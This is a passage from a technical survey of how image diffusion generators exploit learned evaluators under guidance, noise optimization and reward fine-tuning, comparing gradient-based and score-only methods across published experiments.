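*GradCheck* (2024) reports a much larger gap between robust and non-robust classifiers. Guidance with the robust one gave an accuracy over 80 percentage points higher, measured by whether the guiding classifier itself recognizes the intended class in the finished image, and an FID 100 points lower. The non-robust classifier's gradient changed direction too much from one step to the next, so it mostly failed to raise even this proxy score. The failure was therefore not exploitation, which would have raised the score. Applying the classifier to the predicted clean image and smoothing the gradient over successive steps brought the accuracy to almost 86% and the FID to about 24, a better FID than the unmodified robust classifier's.

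### Noisy images or predicted clean images

*Training-free guidance* avoids training a special classifier for every purpose. It applies an existing evaluator to x̂₀, the predicted clean image, and backpropagates through the evaluator and the denoising network to xₜ. Any differentiable evaluator can then steer the sampler, whether it scores style, layout or how well the image matches a sketch.

Training-free guidance only approximates p(y | xₜ). The exact value is the classifier's output averaged over all the clean images that could have produced xₜ, but training-free guidance averages the images first and then classifies the result. Suppose xₜ is equally compatible with an indigo bird facing left and one facing right, and the classifier gives each clean image a probability of 0.9. The correct p(y | xₜ) is then 0.9, but x̂₀ is a blurred overlay of the two birds, and the classifier might output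 any probability for it.

*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the shortcut is also more sensitive to adversarial gradients. If a loss never exceeds C, its average over Gaussian noise of size σ cannot have a slope above about 0.8C/σ. With C = 1, the limit is 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 80 at σ = 0.01. This averaging is the same blurring that hid the ripples from a score-only search, and it weakens as the noise decreases towards the end of sampling. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to such an average, but an ordinary classifier applied to x̂₀ has no such limit on its slope.

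The limit applies to the exact average, which a trained network only approximates. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* extends Srinivas and Fleuret's proof to classifiers trained on noisy images, so training on noise alone does not guarantee good gradients.

Shen and colleagues' experiments still support the comparison. They started from random backgrounds and followed a classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a diffusion model. This produced shapes resembling the target birds with a classifier trained on noisy images, but not with an ordinary ResNet-50. They then used the ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards "indigo bird". In one run, the classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the model failed to produce the bird. The run exploited the classifier despite the diffusion prior, and the loss alone would not have revealed this.

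Their remedy resembles one from feature visualization. At each step, they average the gradient over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly masked copies of x̂₀. With ten kinds of transformation, the colour and shape of the target began to appear in the ResNet-50's gradient. They combined this with a better rule for the step size and used one CLIP model to guide an ImageNet generator. Scored by a larger CLIP model, the results reached 27.7, against 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier methods. The two CLIP models may share errors, and the score does not separate the effects of the two changes. Shen and colleagues say that extra training is needed to eliminate adversarial gradients completely.

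### Optimizing the starting noise

Guidance can push an intermediate image somewhere the diffusion model would not have gone. Noise optimization leaves the sampler alone and changes only the noise that goes into it:

maximize r(G(z, c), c) over z,

where G is the complete generator, z the noise and c the prompt. Every candidate is then an output of the unchanged generator, which might seem to rule out exploitation.

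DOODL, which introduced this approach for text-to-image models, takes about ten minutes per image. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) estimates that one standard set of prompts would take about 775 GPU-hours. Backpropagating through many denoising steps can also make the gradient explode or vanish. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using generators that need only one denoising step. Fifty rounds of gradient ascent then take 20 to 50 seconds.

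Eyring and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated generator should not show reward hacking as long as its noise stays close to the distribution it was trained on. They therefore add a term that keeps the length of the noise vector typical:

K(z) = (d − 1) · log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2,

where d is the number of values in z. The term is largest when ‖z‖ = √(d − 1), which is about 128 for a noise vector of 16,384 values. They also limit the number of steps and maximize a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's score, so that no single evaluator's errors dominate.

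The results partly support them. When they rewarded one colour channel and penalized the other two, the optimizer recoloured a car and then its background, but the picture did not become a solid block of colour. In their user studies, people preferred the optimized images nearly twice as often as images from Stable Diffusion XL, a larger generator that takes many steps, so an evaluator's gradient can produce gains that people recognize. Success also depends on the starting point. *CARINOX* (2025) warns that gradient ascent from a single noise vector can get trapped at a poor local peak, so it starts from several and keeps the best result.

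Requiring a typical length is still a weak constraint. A vector of 16,384 ones has a length of exactly 128, but random sampling would practically never produce it. An optimizer can also move 20 units along one direction, which lengthens the vector only from 128 to 129.6, and then shrink the whole vector by about 1% to restore its length. In the earlier worked example, reaching 20 along one direction by chance would take about 10⁸⁸ samples.

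Such improbable noise can make the image stop matching the prompt. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, optimized both the starting noise and the fresh noise that some samplers add at every step, which gives the optimizer many more values to adjust and raises the score faster. When they prompted for a "black duck" and rewarded brightness, the duck was white after 50 optimization steps. They trace such failures to noise that almost never occurred in the generator's training, which makes its denoising estimates unreliable.

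Their penalty tests more than the length of the noise. It divides the noise into pairs of values, checks whether the pairs have the average and correlations expected of Gaussian noise, and repeats the check after random shuffles. With the penalty, images matched their prompts better at the same brightness. When Tang and colleagues maximized the LAION score, the penalty also kept the held-out HPSv2 and PickScore scores from falling and hardly slowed the optimization.

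Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *MIRA* that constraining the noise is not enough. Given the prompt "an image of a fly", direct noise optimization with its penalty on unusual noise produced a picture that had a high LAION score but did not show a fly. When they rewarded darkness, it produced an almost black picture without the white cat described in the prompt. Zhai and colleagues' own method instead penalizes changes in the distribution of images. Over 45 animal prompts, its images stayed much closer to the generator's ordinary output, at a distance of 0.063 on a measure that compares two sets of images, while direct noise optimization's were at 0.281.

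They also give a theoretical reason, which is less convincing. They prove that two nearby noise vectors can lead to very different images, but a different image is not necessarily a bad one. If both vectors are typical, both images should be ordinary outputs of the generator. The more serious problem is that a penalty can test only some of the properties of typical noise, and an optimizer can still change the others.

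People's choices confirm that the drift matters. In a study with 100 participants, Zhai and colleagues' images won 80.3% of comparisons against direct noise optimization when both methods maximized the LAION score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, despite having lower LAION scores. When the methods maximized HPSv2 instead, the images won 55.75% of comparisons against direct noise optimization on Stable Diffusion XL and 63.35% against ReNO on a one-step generator. The margins may have been smaller because HPSv2, unlike the LAION predictor, takes the prompt into account, so ignoring the prompt raises the score less, although the generators and prompts also changed.

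## Fine-tuning generators on aesthetic and preference gradients

Reward-gradient fine-tuning applies the evaluator's gradient to the generator's weights instead of to the noise. Clark and colleagues write the objective as

J(θ) = E[r(G_θ(z, c), c)],

which is the average score of the images that a generator with weights θ produces from random noise z and training prompts c. Each training step estimates the gradient of this average from a few images (4 or 16 in their runs) and moves θ along it.

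### From the score to the weights

Call the starting noise x_T and the finished image x₀, and let each denoising step turn xₜ into xₜ₋₁. The evaluator's input gradient ∂r/∂x₀ gives the direction in which the finished image should change, and the backward pass converts that into a change of weights. The same weights act at every step, so the full gradient is a sum with one term per step:

∂r/∂θ = Σₜ (∂r/∂x₀) · J₁J₂⋯Jₜ₋₁ · (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ).

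Here ∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ is the direct effect of the weights on one step, and Jₛ describes how a small change in xₛ affects xₛ₋₁. With 50 steps, the term for the last step (t = 1) has no J factors, and the term for the first step (t = 50) has 49. In Stable Diffusion, the decoder from latent to pixels adds one more factor.

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of all 50 steps. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimate that storing them takes about a terabyte of GPU memory for Stable Diffusion. They reduce this to 15 gigabytes with two techniques that Clark and colleagues also use. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million entries, while B and A together have 16,000 at rank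 8. LoRA roughly halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing saves most of the rest by storing only a few intermediate results and recomputing the others during the backward pass.

### Which denoising steps to train through

The earliest of these methods, ReFL, avoids the long products of J factors. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's score for the predicted clean image x̂₀ during 40-step sampling runs. Every image scored low up to step 15. Good images began to score higher than the rest between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally separated good images from bad. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a random point in the last ten steps, takes one step with gradients, jumps to x̂₀ and scores it. To slow overfitting, it mixes in ordinary training on captioned images. On prompts from real users, people preferred the fine-tuned model's images to those of the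 original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, scores the finished picture instead of a prediction. In its basic form it backpropagates through the whole sampling chain. A variant, DRaFT-K, keeps only the terms for the last K steps. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with several values of K and measured the average HPSv2 score on test prompts:

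| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

Backpropagating through five steps gave a slightly higher score than one, but one step gave the best score for the computation it used.

The one-step gradient is not the true gradient of J, because it ignores the weights' effect at earlier steps. It was almost perpendicular to the gradients that Clark and colleagues computed through more than 30 steps. Its advantage is that it avoids a long product of J factors. If each factor lengthened the gradient by 20%, 49 of them would multiply its length by about 7,600, and the terms for the earliest steps would swamp the others. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as K grew. Clipping every gradient to a very small maximum length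 helped the 50-step version substantially and made almost no difference to DRaFT-1. This is consistent with exploding gradients being the problem, although clipping did not close the whole gap.

Training through only the last sampling step can change more than an image's finishing touches, because all 50 steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues tested this by starting sampling with the original weights and switching to the tuned ones near the end. The images changed substantially only when the tuned weights ran for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

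DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") makes the one-step gradient less noisy. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, removes it in one step and scores the result, then repeats this with different noise and adds up the gradients. Two repetitions made training about twice as efficient for roughly 10% more computation, because generating the image, which takes most of the computation, happens only once.

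Prabhudesai and colleagues came to a different conclusion about K, the number of steps to backpropagate through. When their method, AlignProp, backpropagated through all 50 steps, the generator produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. They therefore draw K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. In their test on HPSv2, this scored 3.30, compared with 3.14 for a fixed K of 10 and 2.91 for a K of 1. Xu and colleagues also report that training on the last step alone was very unstable.

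Xu and colleagues trained on ImageReward. The other two groups both trained on HPSv2, but they started from different versions of Stable Diffusion and applied LoRA to different layers, so the conflict is unresolved. AlignProp's scores appear to be on a scale ten times DRaFT's, since its untuned generator scores about 2.7. If so, its best result corresponds to 0.330 on DRaFT's scale, below DRaFT-1's 0.347. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but it suggests that AlignProp's poor result at K = 1 came from the training setup and not from the one-step gradient.

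### Better pictures, then the same picture

In the DRaFT runs on the LAION predictor, the animal pictures improved at first, then collapsed into nearly identical high-scoring images. Because this predictor does not take the prompt as input, its score does not penalize such a collapse.

AlignProp raised the average LAION score from 5.7 to 8.9 on its training animals and to 8.7 on animals it had not trained on, so overfitting to the prompts can't be the main cause of the high scores. But 8.9 is very high for this predictor, which gives the median cityscape in a large collection of paintings 5.97. Without human ratings of the same images, we can't tell how much of the increase reflects a real improvement in how the images look.

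The choice of evaluator strongly affects the style. On the same animal prompts, Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 gave more colourful and less photographic pictures than training on PickScore or the LAION predictor. The style also spread to subjects other than animals. When they trained a generator at larger scale on a weighted sum of all three evaluators, it sometimes drew richly detailed pictures even though the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

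The HPSv2 scores suggest exploitation. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with DRaFT-LV raised its score by 0.084. That is twice the 0.042 gap on the same benchmark between GLIDE, an early and weak generator, and the much stronger Stable Diffusion XL. A few hours of fine-tuning can hardly have improved an old generator that much. When Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore instead, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, about a fifth as much. Some of the remaining four fifths may reflect tastes that HPSv2's annotators had and PickScore's users did not. The rest is probably error specific to HPSv2.

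In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and XL with DRaFT-1. The tuned generators scored consistently lower than the originals on CLIP's text-match score. This is weak evidence that they followed prompts less well, since extra detail can also lower the score. But the researchers also noticed that prompts containing the word "photo" now produced cartoon-like, dreamy pictures, which clearly don't follow the prompt.

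Gradient training can also produce improvements that people notice. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and collected 500 responses for each question. Raters preferred AlignProp's images to the original generator's 79.2% of the time for image quality and 65.6% of the time for agreement with the prompt. Against ReFL, the figures were 71.2% and 65.0%. In Clark and colleagues' larger run, the tuned generator almost always correctly depicted "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original did so less than half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 both compare the image with the prompt, so their gradients can correct missing content, such as the raccoon, as well as add colour.

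### Cat fur on a bear

Clark and colleagues also used a classifier as the evaluator, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They prompted the generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and rewarded it when the classifier labeled the picture a cat. The tuned generator mostly kept the animal's shape and gave it cat-like texture. Earlier research had found that such classifiers rely heavily on texture, and the optimization exploited this.

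The exploit is easy to see and describe. Gradient ascent on the pixels of a bear photograph could have produced the label "cat" with changes too small to notice. Here the optimizer could change the picture only by changing a network that had learned to draw natural images, and such networks draw furry surfaces well. Fine-tuning can therefore make an evaluator's hidden bias visible. Fine-tuning also has to find changes that work for many noise vectors at once, so a pattern fitted to the pixels of a single image is less useful.

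This protection is weaker in fine-tuning because each update changes the diffusion model that supplies the image prior. Guidance leaves that model fixed, so it keeps pulling the image back towards natural ones. When Clark and colleagues rewarded pictures that JPEG compresses badly, long training filled them with strong high-frequency texture, the subjects lost their meaning, and an octopus grew more than eight arms. Training on CLIP's text-match score raised that score, but image quality declined after many steps.

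### Why maximizing the average score removes variety

Clark and colleagues regard the collapse under the LAION predictor as a sign of deficiencies in the evaluator. Jena and colleagues argue that a collapse follows from the objective itself. They consider an optimizer that can choose any probability distribution p over images for a given prompt, and ask which p maximizes

∫ p(x) r(x) dx, subject to ∫ p(x) dx = 1.

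A generator's average score is highest when it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image. Suppose there are only three possible images, with scores of 5, 7 and 8. Producing each a third of the time gives an average of 6.67. Moving probability from the first two images to the third raises the average until the generator produces only the third, when the average is 8. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them gives the same average.

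They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but it holds for every score function, including the true quality r*, so it does not show that r rises while true quality stalls or falls. If r* scores each picture separately and one picture of a lion is the best possible, a perfect evaluator leads to that picture every time, and the images lose variety but not quality.

The proof also doesn't involve gradients, so it applies equally to an optimizer that uses only scores. Jena and colleagues note that it makes no assumption about the fine-tuning algorithm. It shows where unlimited optimization ends, but not how fast any method gets there or what the pictures look like on the way.

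The proof also assumes complete freedom to choose p, which a generator with LoRA does not have, so the evidence for real generators is empirical. Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and compared samples from before and after training for the prompt "an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic". The six samples from the original generator differed in pose and background, while the six from the tuned one looked much alike.

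When an evaluator takes the prompt as input, the score has a separate maximum for each prompt. Optimizing against it should lead to one lion and one rabbit, so a generator that draws the same picture for both has not maximized its score. Under the LAION predictor, one picture for everything is optimal. The disputed collapse therefore has two causes. The objective reduces variety within a prompt, and variety between prompts is lost because the predictor doesn't take the prompt as input.

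Second, Jena and colleagues assume that the score is not flat at its maximum. A text-recognition reward that reaches its limit of 1.0 whenever the words are legible gives the same score to a vast number of pictures, so producing varied images doesn't lower the score, but the objective does nothing to preserve that variety. A penalty for moving away from the original generator changes the optimum itself from a single image to a spread of images.

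### Why dropout in the evaluator does not help

Dropout switches off a random part of a network each time it runs. Clark and colleagues applied it to the LAION predictor during training, hoping a varying score would be harder to overfit. The generator still collapsed, even when dropout switched off 95% of the units.

Jena and colleagues explain this with one line of algebra. Let u be the random choice of units and r_u(x) the score that results. The choice of units does not depend on the image, so

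E_x E_u[r_u(x)] = E_x[r̃(x)], with r̃(x) = E_u[r_u(x)].

The average r̃ is itself a fixed score function, so the earlier argument applies to it. If one picture scores 8 or 6 depending on the units and another scores 8 or 5, their averages are 7 and 6.5, and all the probability goes to the first.

This explains why dropout does not restore variety, but r̃ could still be a more accurate evaluator than r, with fewer errors to exploit. That seems unlikely for the LAION predictor, because the part on top of CLIP is a chain of linear layers, and dropout with the usual rescaling leaves its average output unchanged. If Clark and colleagues applied dropout there, r̃ equals r, and dropout only added noise to the gradient.

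### Newer generators and evaluators

The early experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 and small evaluators built on CLIP or BLIP. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FAIL*, used FLUX.1-dev, a far larger and more capable generator, and the much larger evaluator HPSv3. FLUX is a *flow-matching* model, which mixes image and noise in a straight line,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε,

and learns the direction v from image to noise.

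Their gradient method also uses a single step, but it works at any noise level. It generates a complete image, mixes it with known noise ε at a random level t, takes one small denoising step with gradients, and then solves the mixing formula for the clean image. Because the true noise is known, an error in the network's estimate of v hardly affects the result. At t = 0.5 with 28 sampling steps, the recovered image contains only about 7% of that error, whereas a direct jump from xₜ to the predicted clean image would contain 50%. The evaluator therefore receives a nearly clean image even when the training step starts from a noisy one. ReFL could achieve this only by staying near the end of the chain.

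*FAIL* trains a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from 13,000 made by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and uses the discriminator's gradient to fine-tune the generator. The method doesn't use a preference model, but Ma, Li and colleagues also tried replacing the discriminator with one, HPSv3, and used both in another run. UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench test how well pictures follow prompts, and UnifiedReward is a general evaluator.

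| Training of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.71 | 3.297 | 51.8 | 76.7 |
| Imitation of the Gemini pictures | 9.28 | 3.306 | 58.2 | 80.3 |
| Discriminator gradient | 10.82 | 3.394 | 62.2 | 84.1 |
| HPSv3 gradient | 12.21 | 3.425 | 58.5 | 82.2 |
| Both gradients | 12.94 | 3.483 | 60.9 | 84.5 |

With the HPSv3 gradient alone, the pictures became oversaturated and showed high-frequency artifacts. Older systems had the same faults, and a much better evaluator and generator did not prevent them.

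The held-out scores are weaker evidence of reward hacking. Ma, Li and colleagues apply that label because this run's prompt-following scores are well below those of the discriminator run, but all of them are higher than the original FLUX.1-dev's. Their own method starts from the generator that had already been trained to imitate the Gemini pictures. If the HPSv3 run started there too, its UniGen score rose only from 58.2 to 58.5, while its HPSv3 score rose by almost three points. That would fit the definition of exploitation for prompt following. For overall quality, human raters would have to judge whether the artifacts outweigh the other changes.

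The run trained with both HPSv3 and the discriminator reached the highest HPSv3 score, 12.94, and beat the HPSv3-only run on every held-out measure. A higher proxy score therefore does not necessarily mean more exploitation. The HPSv3-only run had apparently reached a poor region of the search space, where even HPSv3 scores were lower.

Ma, Li and colleagues saw a clearer failure with a weaker evaluator, which they trained themselves. It had the same architecture as their discriminator, and its training pairs always labeled a Gemini picture as better than FLUX's own. After 50 steps along its gradient, the generator scored 10.18 on HPSv3 and 3.341 on UnifiedReward. After 400 steps, those scores had fallen to 8.90 and 3.256, and both prompt-following scores had also fallen, although the training reward had increased. UnifiedReward then rated the pictures below those of the original generator.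 The evaluator could have rewarded any trait that separates Gemini's pictures from FLUX's, whether or not people care about it.

The problem on FLUX also occurs without the scorer's gradients. *GARDO* (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 with Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that uses only scores, and found that the trained model added unnecessary or unwanted details.

Better optimization also does not have to increase reward hacking. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts many reward-based fine-tuning methods in one framework, reports that its improved versions do not hack the reward excessively compared with the methods they build on. Part of the evidence is that training on GenEval, a benchmark that uses a detector to check for requested objects, also raised CLIP's text-match score, which the paper takes as a sign that the gain was real. PickScore fell slightly late in training, which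 the paper attributes to GenEval rewarding simple, unambiguous pictures. The text-match score is doubtful evidence, because *GDRO* found that such a score rose while hacking got worse on a similar task. The comparison also cannot reveal faults that the old and new versions share.

There is less evidence for video. Ma, Li and colleagues applied the discriminator gradient to Wan2.1, a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator, using 81-frame clips from a larger model as examples. The discriminator worked on the compressed latents, so the backward pass did not need to go through the video decoder. The overall score on VBench, a video benchmark, rose from 68.5 to 74.8, compared with 73.0 for plain imitation of the same clips. Because the discriminator keeps learning as the generator changes, the result does not show what would happen if a video generator followed the gradient of a fixed preference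 model for equally long.

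## Gradients compared with scores alone: is exploitation worse?

Generators exploit evaluators both when training follows the evaluator's gradient and when it uses only scores. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suspect that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to exploitation because they have direct access to the gradient. That could be true in three ways:

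- Gradients reach high proxy scores faster.
- They find different errors in the evaluator.
- At the same proxy score, they produce worse images.

If gradients only raise the score faster, stopping the training sooner removes the extra risk. If they produce worse images at the same score, a developer who has the choice should use scores alone.

### How a generator learns from scores alone

The usual baseline is DDPO, a policy-gradient method that Black and colleagues published in 2023. It needs a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at every denoising step. The next image xₜ₋₁ is then a random draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the generator computes, so the probability of each draw has a simple formula. Training follows

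∇J = E[r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)].

The gradient on the right is the gradient of the generator's log-probabilities with respect to its weights. The evaluator contributes only the number r(x₀, c), so it could be a person or a non-differentiable program.

Suppose the generator set the mean of one value at 0.50 and random noise moved the value to 0.53. The update moves the mean towards 0.53 if the finished picture scores above average, and away from 0.53 if it scores below. In practice, the method subtracts the average score from r. It applies the picture's single score to thousands of random changes at every step, although most of them had little effect on the score, so it has to average over many pictures to find which changes helped.

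Flow-GRPO applies the same idea to flow-matching models. It generates a group of pictures for each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four pictures score 31.00, 31.01, 31.02 and 31.03, their weights in the update are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 20, 25, 30 and 35 would give the same weights. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) argues that this rescaling makes the generator optimize for tiny, meaningless differences between scores. In its run on HPSv2, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160. This exploitation comes from how the method processes scores and needs no gradient from the evaluator.

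### Speed

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the LAION predictor's score on the 45 animal prompts more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO reached 7.4 after scoring 50,000 pictures, so if the ratio counts scored pictures, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 to reach that score. Clark and colleagues got the DDPO figures from its developers because the published ones came from a faulty implementation.

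In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DRaFT was about 1.4 times as fast as reinforcement learning, not 200 times. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts from real users. DRaFT took 8.4 hours, and their reinforcement learning method, a scaled-up policy-gradient relative of DDPO, took 12.1. DRaFT needed about 4,000 steps to converge, compared with about 1,000 for reinforcement learning, but each step used fewer pictures. DRaFT's backward pass uses so much memory that each GPU handled only 3 pictures at a time, compared with 16 for reinforcement learning. With 128 GPUs, that makes 384 pictures per step for DRaFT and 2,048 for reinforcement learning, or about 1.5 million and 2 million pictures in total.

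Zhang and colleagues' version of DRaFT may also have been slower than necessary. It finished with an ImageReward score of 0.818, while ReFL, which also uses the gradient, reached 1.290 in only 6.9 hours. In Clark and colleagues' tests on HPSv2, the same variant of DRaFT had scored slightly higher than ReFL. Evidently, how well a method is set up can matter as much as whether it uses a gradient.

Methods that use only scores have since become much faster. In *Advantage Weighted Matching*, Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026) prove that DDPO in effect trains the generator to recover the slightly less noisy image xₜ₋₁ from xₜ, whereas ordinary training targets the clean image x₀. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one varies more, so learning takes longer. Their method uses the ordinary training loss, multiplying each picture's loss by how far its score is above or below average. On Stable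 Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it matched Flow-GRPO's PickScore with about 35 times less computation and its text-rendering accuracy with 19 times less. On FLUX, the reductions were about sevenfold and eightfold.

Two methods that never differentiate the evaluator differ by a factor of 35, which shows how much such ratios depend on the baseline. More recently, *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that SRPO, which backpropagates through the reward model, trained 75 times more efficiently than DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO. This result favours gradients, but the same caution about the baseline applies.

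*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a comparison of two similar pictures. The method starts both from the same noise and adds slightly different random noise to each during denoising, so the pictures differ in some details. The difference between their scores, ΔR, times the difference between the pictures, Δx, always points from the worse picture to the better one, and the method trains every denoising step to move in that direction. It reached a given score 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO's standard configuration and 5 times faster than a quicker Flow-GRPO configuration with fewer sampling steps.

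McAllister and colleagues also compared their method with ReFL and several others on PickScore. Theirs reached the highest score, 23.76, after 400,000 pictures. They had to estimate how many pictures ReFL used, so the comparison is only rough evidence about speed. But it shows that a method without gradient access can reach a higher proxy score than one with it.

The advantage of gradients can also disappear when the optimizer changes only the starting noise. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of improving the noise for an ImageNet generator. The first used the evaluator's gradient, backpropagated through the whole sampler. The second repeatedly tried a few nearby noise vectors and kept the best. Each round of the gradient method took about three times as much computation as a round without the backward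 pass. With computation roughly matched, the gradient method improved faster at first but had no significant lead at high computation. It was tested with only one step size, so better tuning might have helped it.

An optimizer that receives only scores can still build its own gradient. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) turned a copy of the generator into a *critic*, a network that predicts the final picture's score from a half-finished, noisy latent. They trained the critic on the scores of sampled pictures. Because the critic is differentiable, the sampler can follow its gradient, much as in classifier guidance. This works even for GenEval, whose pass-or-fail checks provide no useful gradient. Withholding an evaluator's weights therefore forces an optimizer to make more queries but does not prevent it from using gradients. The critic's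 gradient may differ from the evaluator's, especially in fine detail that the sampled pictures did not cover.

Using the evaluator's gradient usually saves computation, but the saving ranges from enormous to nothing, depending on the methods and what they are allowed to change.

### Different errors

Zhang and colleagues show images becoming over-detailed and filling with high-frequency noise as ReFL training proceeds. The noise looks like what plain gradient ascent on pixels produces. Random probes tend to blur such fine patterns away, so training on scores alone might produce coarser, more visible faults.

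Hong and colleagues' experiments seem to fit that expectation. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro by policy gradient for about 3,000 steps, with a separate run for each evaluator. Training on HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, while Grounding DINO, an object detector, led to simple scenes built around the requested objects. The warped objects and merged bodies mentioned earlier appeared in every run.

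GPT-4o's ratings confirm that training on HPS harmed the seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. Its aesthetics rating rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and agreement with the prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.42. All three ratings rose for the one-billion-parameter version, even though its pictures had the same kinds of fault. That version started from much lower ratings, so it had more room to improve.

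The gradient may not explain why ReFL produced noise while Janus-Pro produced distorted objects, because the experiments also differed in their image generators and evaluators. Janus-Pro assembles each picture from a fixed vocabulary of small image codes, which makes fine pixel noise hard to produce whatever the training method. Across a wider set of experiments, most of the known faults appear with both gradient-based and score-only methods.

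Oversaturation occurs with or without gradients. Ma, Li and colleagues saw it when they followed HPSv3's gradient on FLUX.1-dev, and *Pref-GRPO* reports it when training on HPSv2's scores alone. The simplest explanation is that these evaluators give higher scores to images with strong colours, so any optimizer that goes far enough will produce oversaturated images.

Optimizing with gradients and optimizing with scores alone can also both lead to words being written into the picture. Fort and Whitaker's gradient ascent on CLIP did this until they added a penalty for text. DDPO, which used only scores, had a vision-language model describe each picture and rewarded descriptions that matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing that many. The oversized lettering in *GDRO* also came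 from training on scores alone, with Flow-GRPO.

Search can also exploit an evaluator that ignores the prompt. Ma, Tong and colleagues, who call this *verifier hacking*, generated about 96 pictures per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and kept the one with the highest LAION score. The average LAION score rose from 5.79 to 6.38, while CLIP's text-match score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. A similar search lowered the texture score from 0.63 to 0.58 on a benchmark that checks whether objects have the requested properties.

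The damage was mild. A language model that graded the pictures on five aspects, including quality and accuracy, gave the selected ones 86.0 out of 100, compared with 84.3 without search. Ma, Tong and colleagues note that every selected picture is still an ordinary output of the unchanged generator. But the search also reached a LAION score of only 6.38, while AlignProp's gradient training reached 8.9, so the comparison does not show what selection would do at an equally high score.

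A search that uses only scores can also produce meaningless images that score highly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, evolved images by random mutation, keeping those to which a classifier gave higher class probabilities. The results looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the classifier labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence. No generator or other prior kept the images natural, so the search could move as far from photographs as gradient ascent does.

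Regular fine patterns also appear in fine-tuning on scores alone. In McAllister and colleagues' long runs, Flow-GRPO's pictures developed grid-like noise after about 500 epochs (rounds of generating and training). The pictures had vertical stripes at epoch 600 and strong horizontal ones at epoch 830, which were gone five epochs later. McAllister and colleagues blame the randomness in Flow-GRPO's updates, most of which has no effect on the score and pushes the generator in arbitrary directions. Because the stripes kept disappearing, they suspect that the evaluator penalizes them, but only weakly.

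If so, the evaluator failed to prevent these stripes but did not reward them, so they are not an exploit in the sense that ReFL's noise might be. Someone looking at the pictures could not tell the two cases apart. Finding out would require removing the pattern from a picture and checking whether its score falls.

McAllister and colleagues' method also suggests why gradients might find additional errors in the evaluator. For small differences, ΔR is approximately g · Δx, where g is the evaluator's input gradient. The average of ΔR · Δx is then approximately

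C · g, with C = E[Δx Δxᵀ].

The matrix C describes how the generator's pictures vary. Suppose an evaluator's score has a slope of 1 with respect to the strength of a fur texture and a slope of 10 with respect to the strength of an invisible checkerboard. The generator often varies the fur (variance 0.04) but hardly ever the checkerboard (variance 0.0001). The gradient is (1, 10), so its checkerboard component is ten times larger than its fur component. The estimate from scores multiplies each slope by its variance, which gives (0.04, 0.001) and makes the fur component forty times larger.

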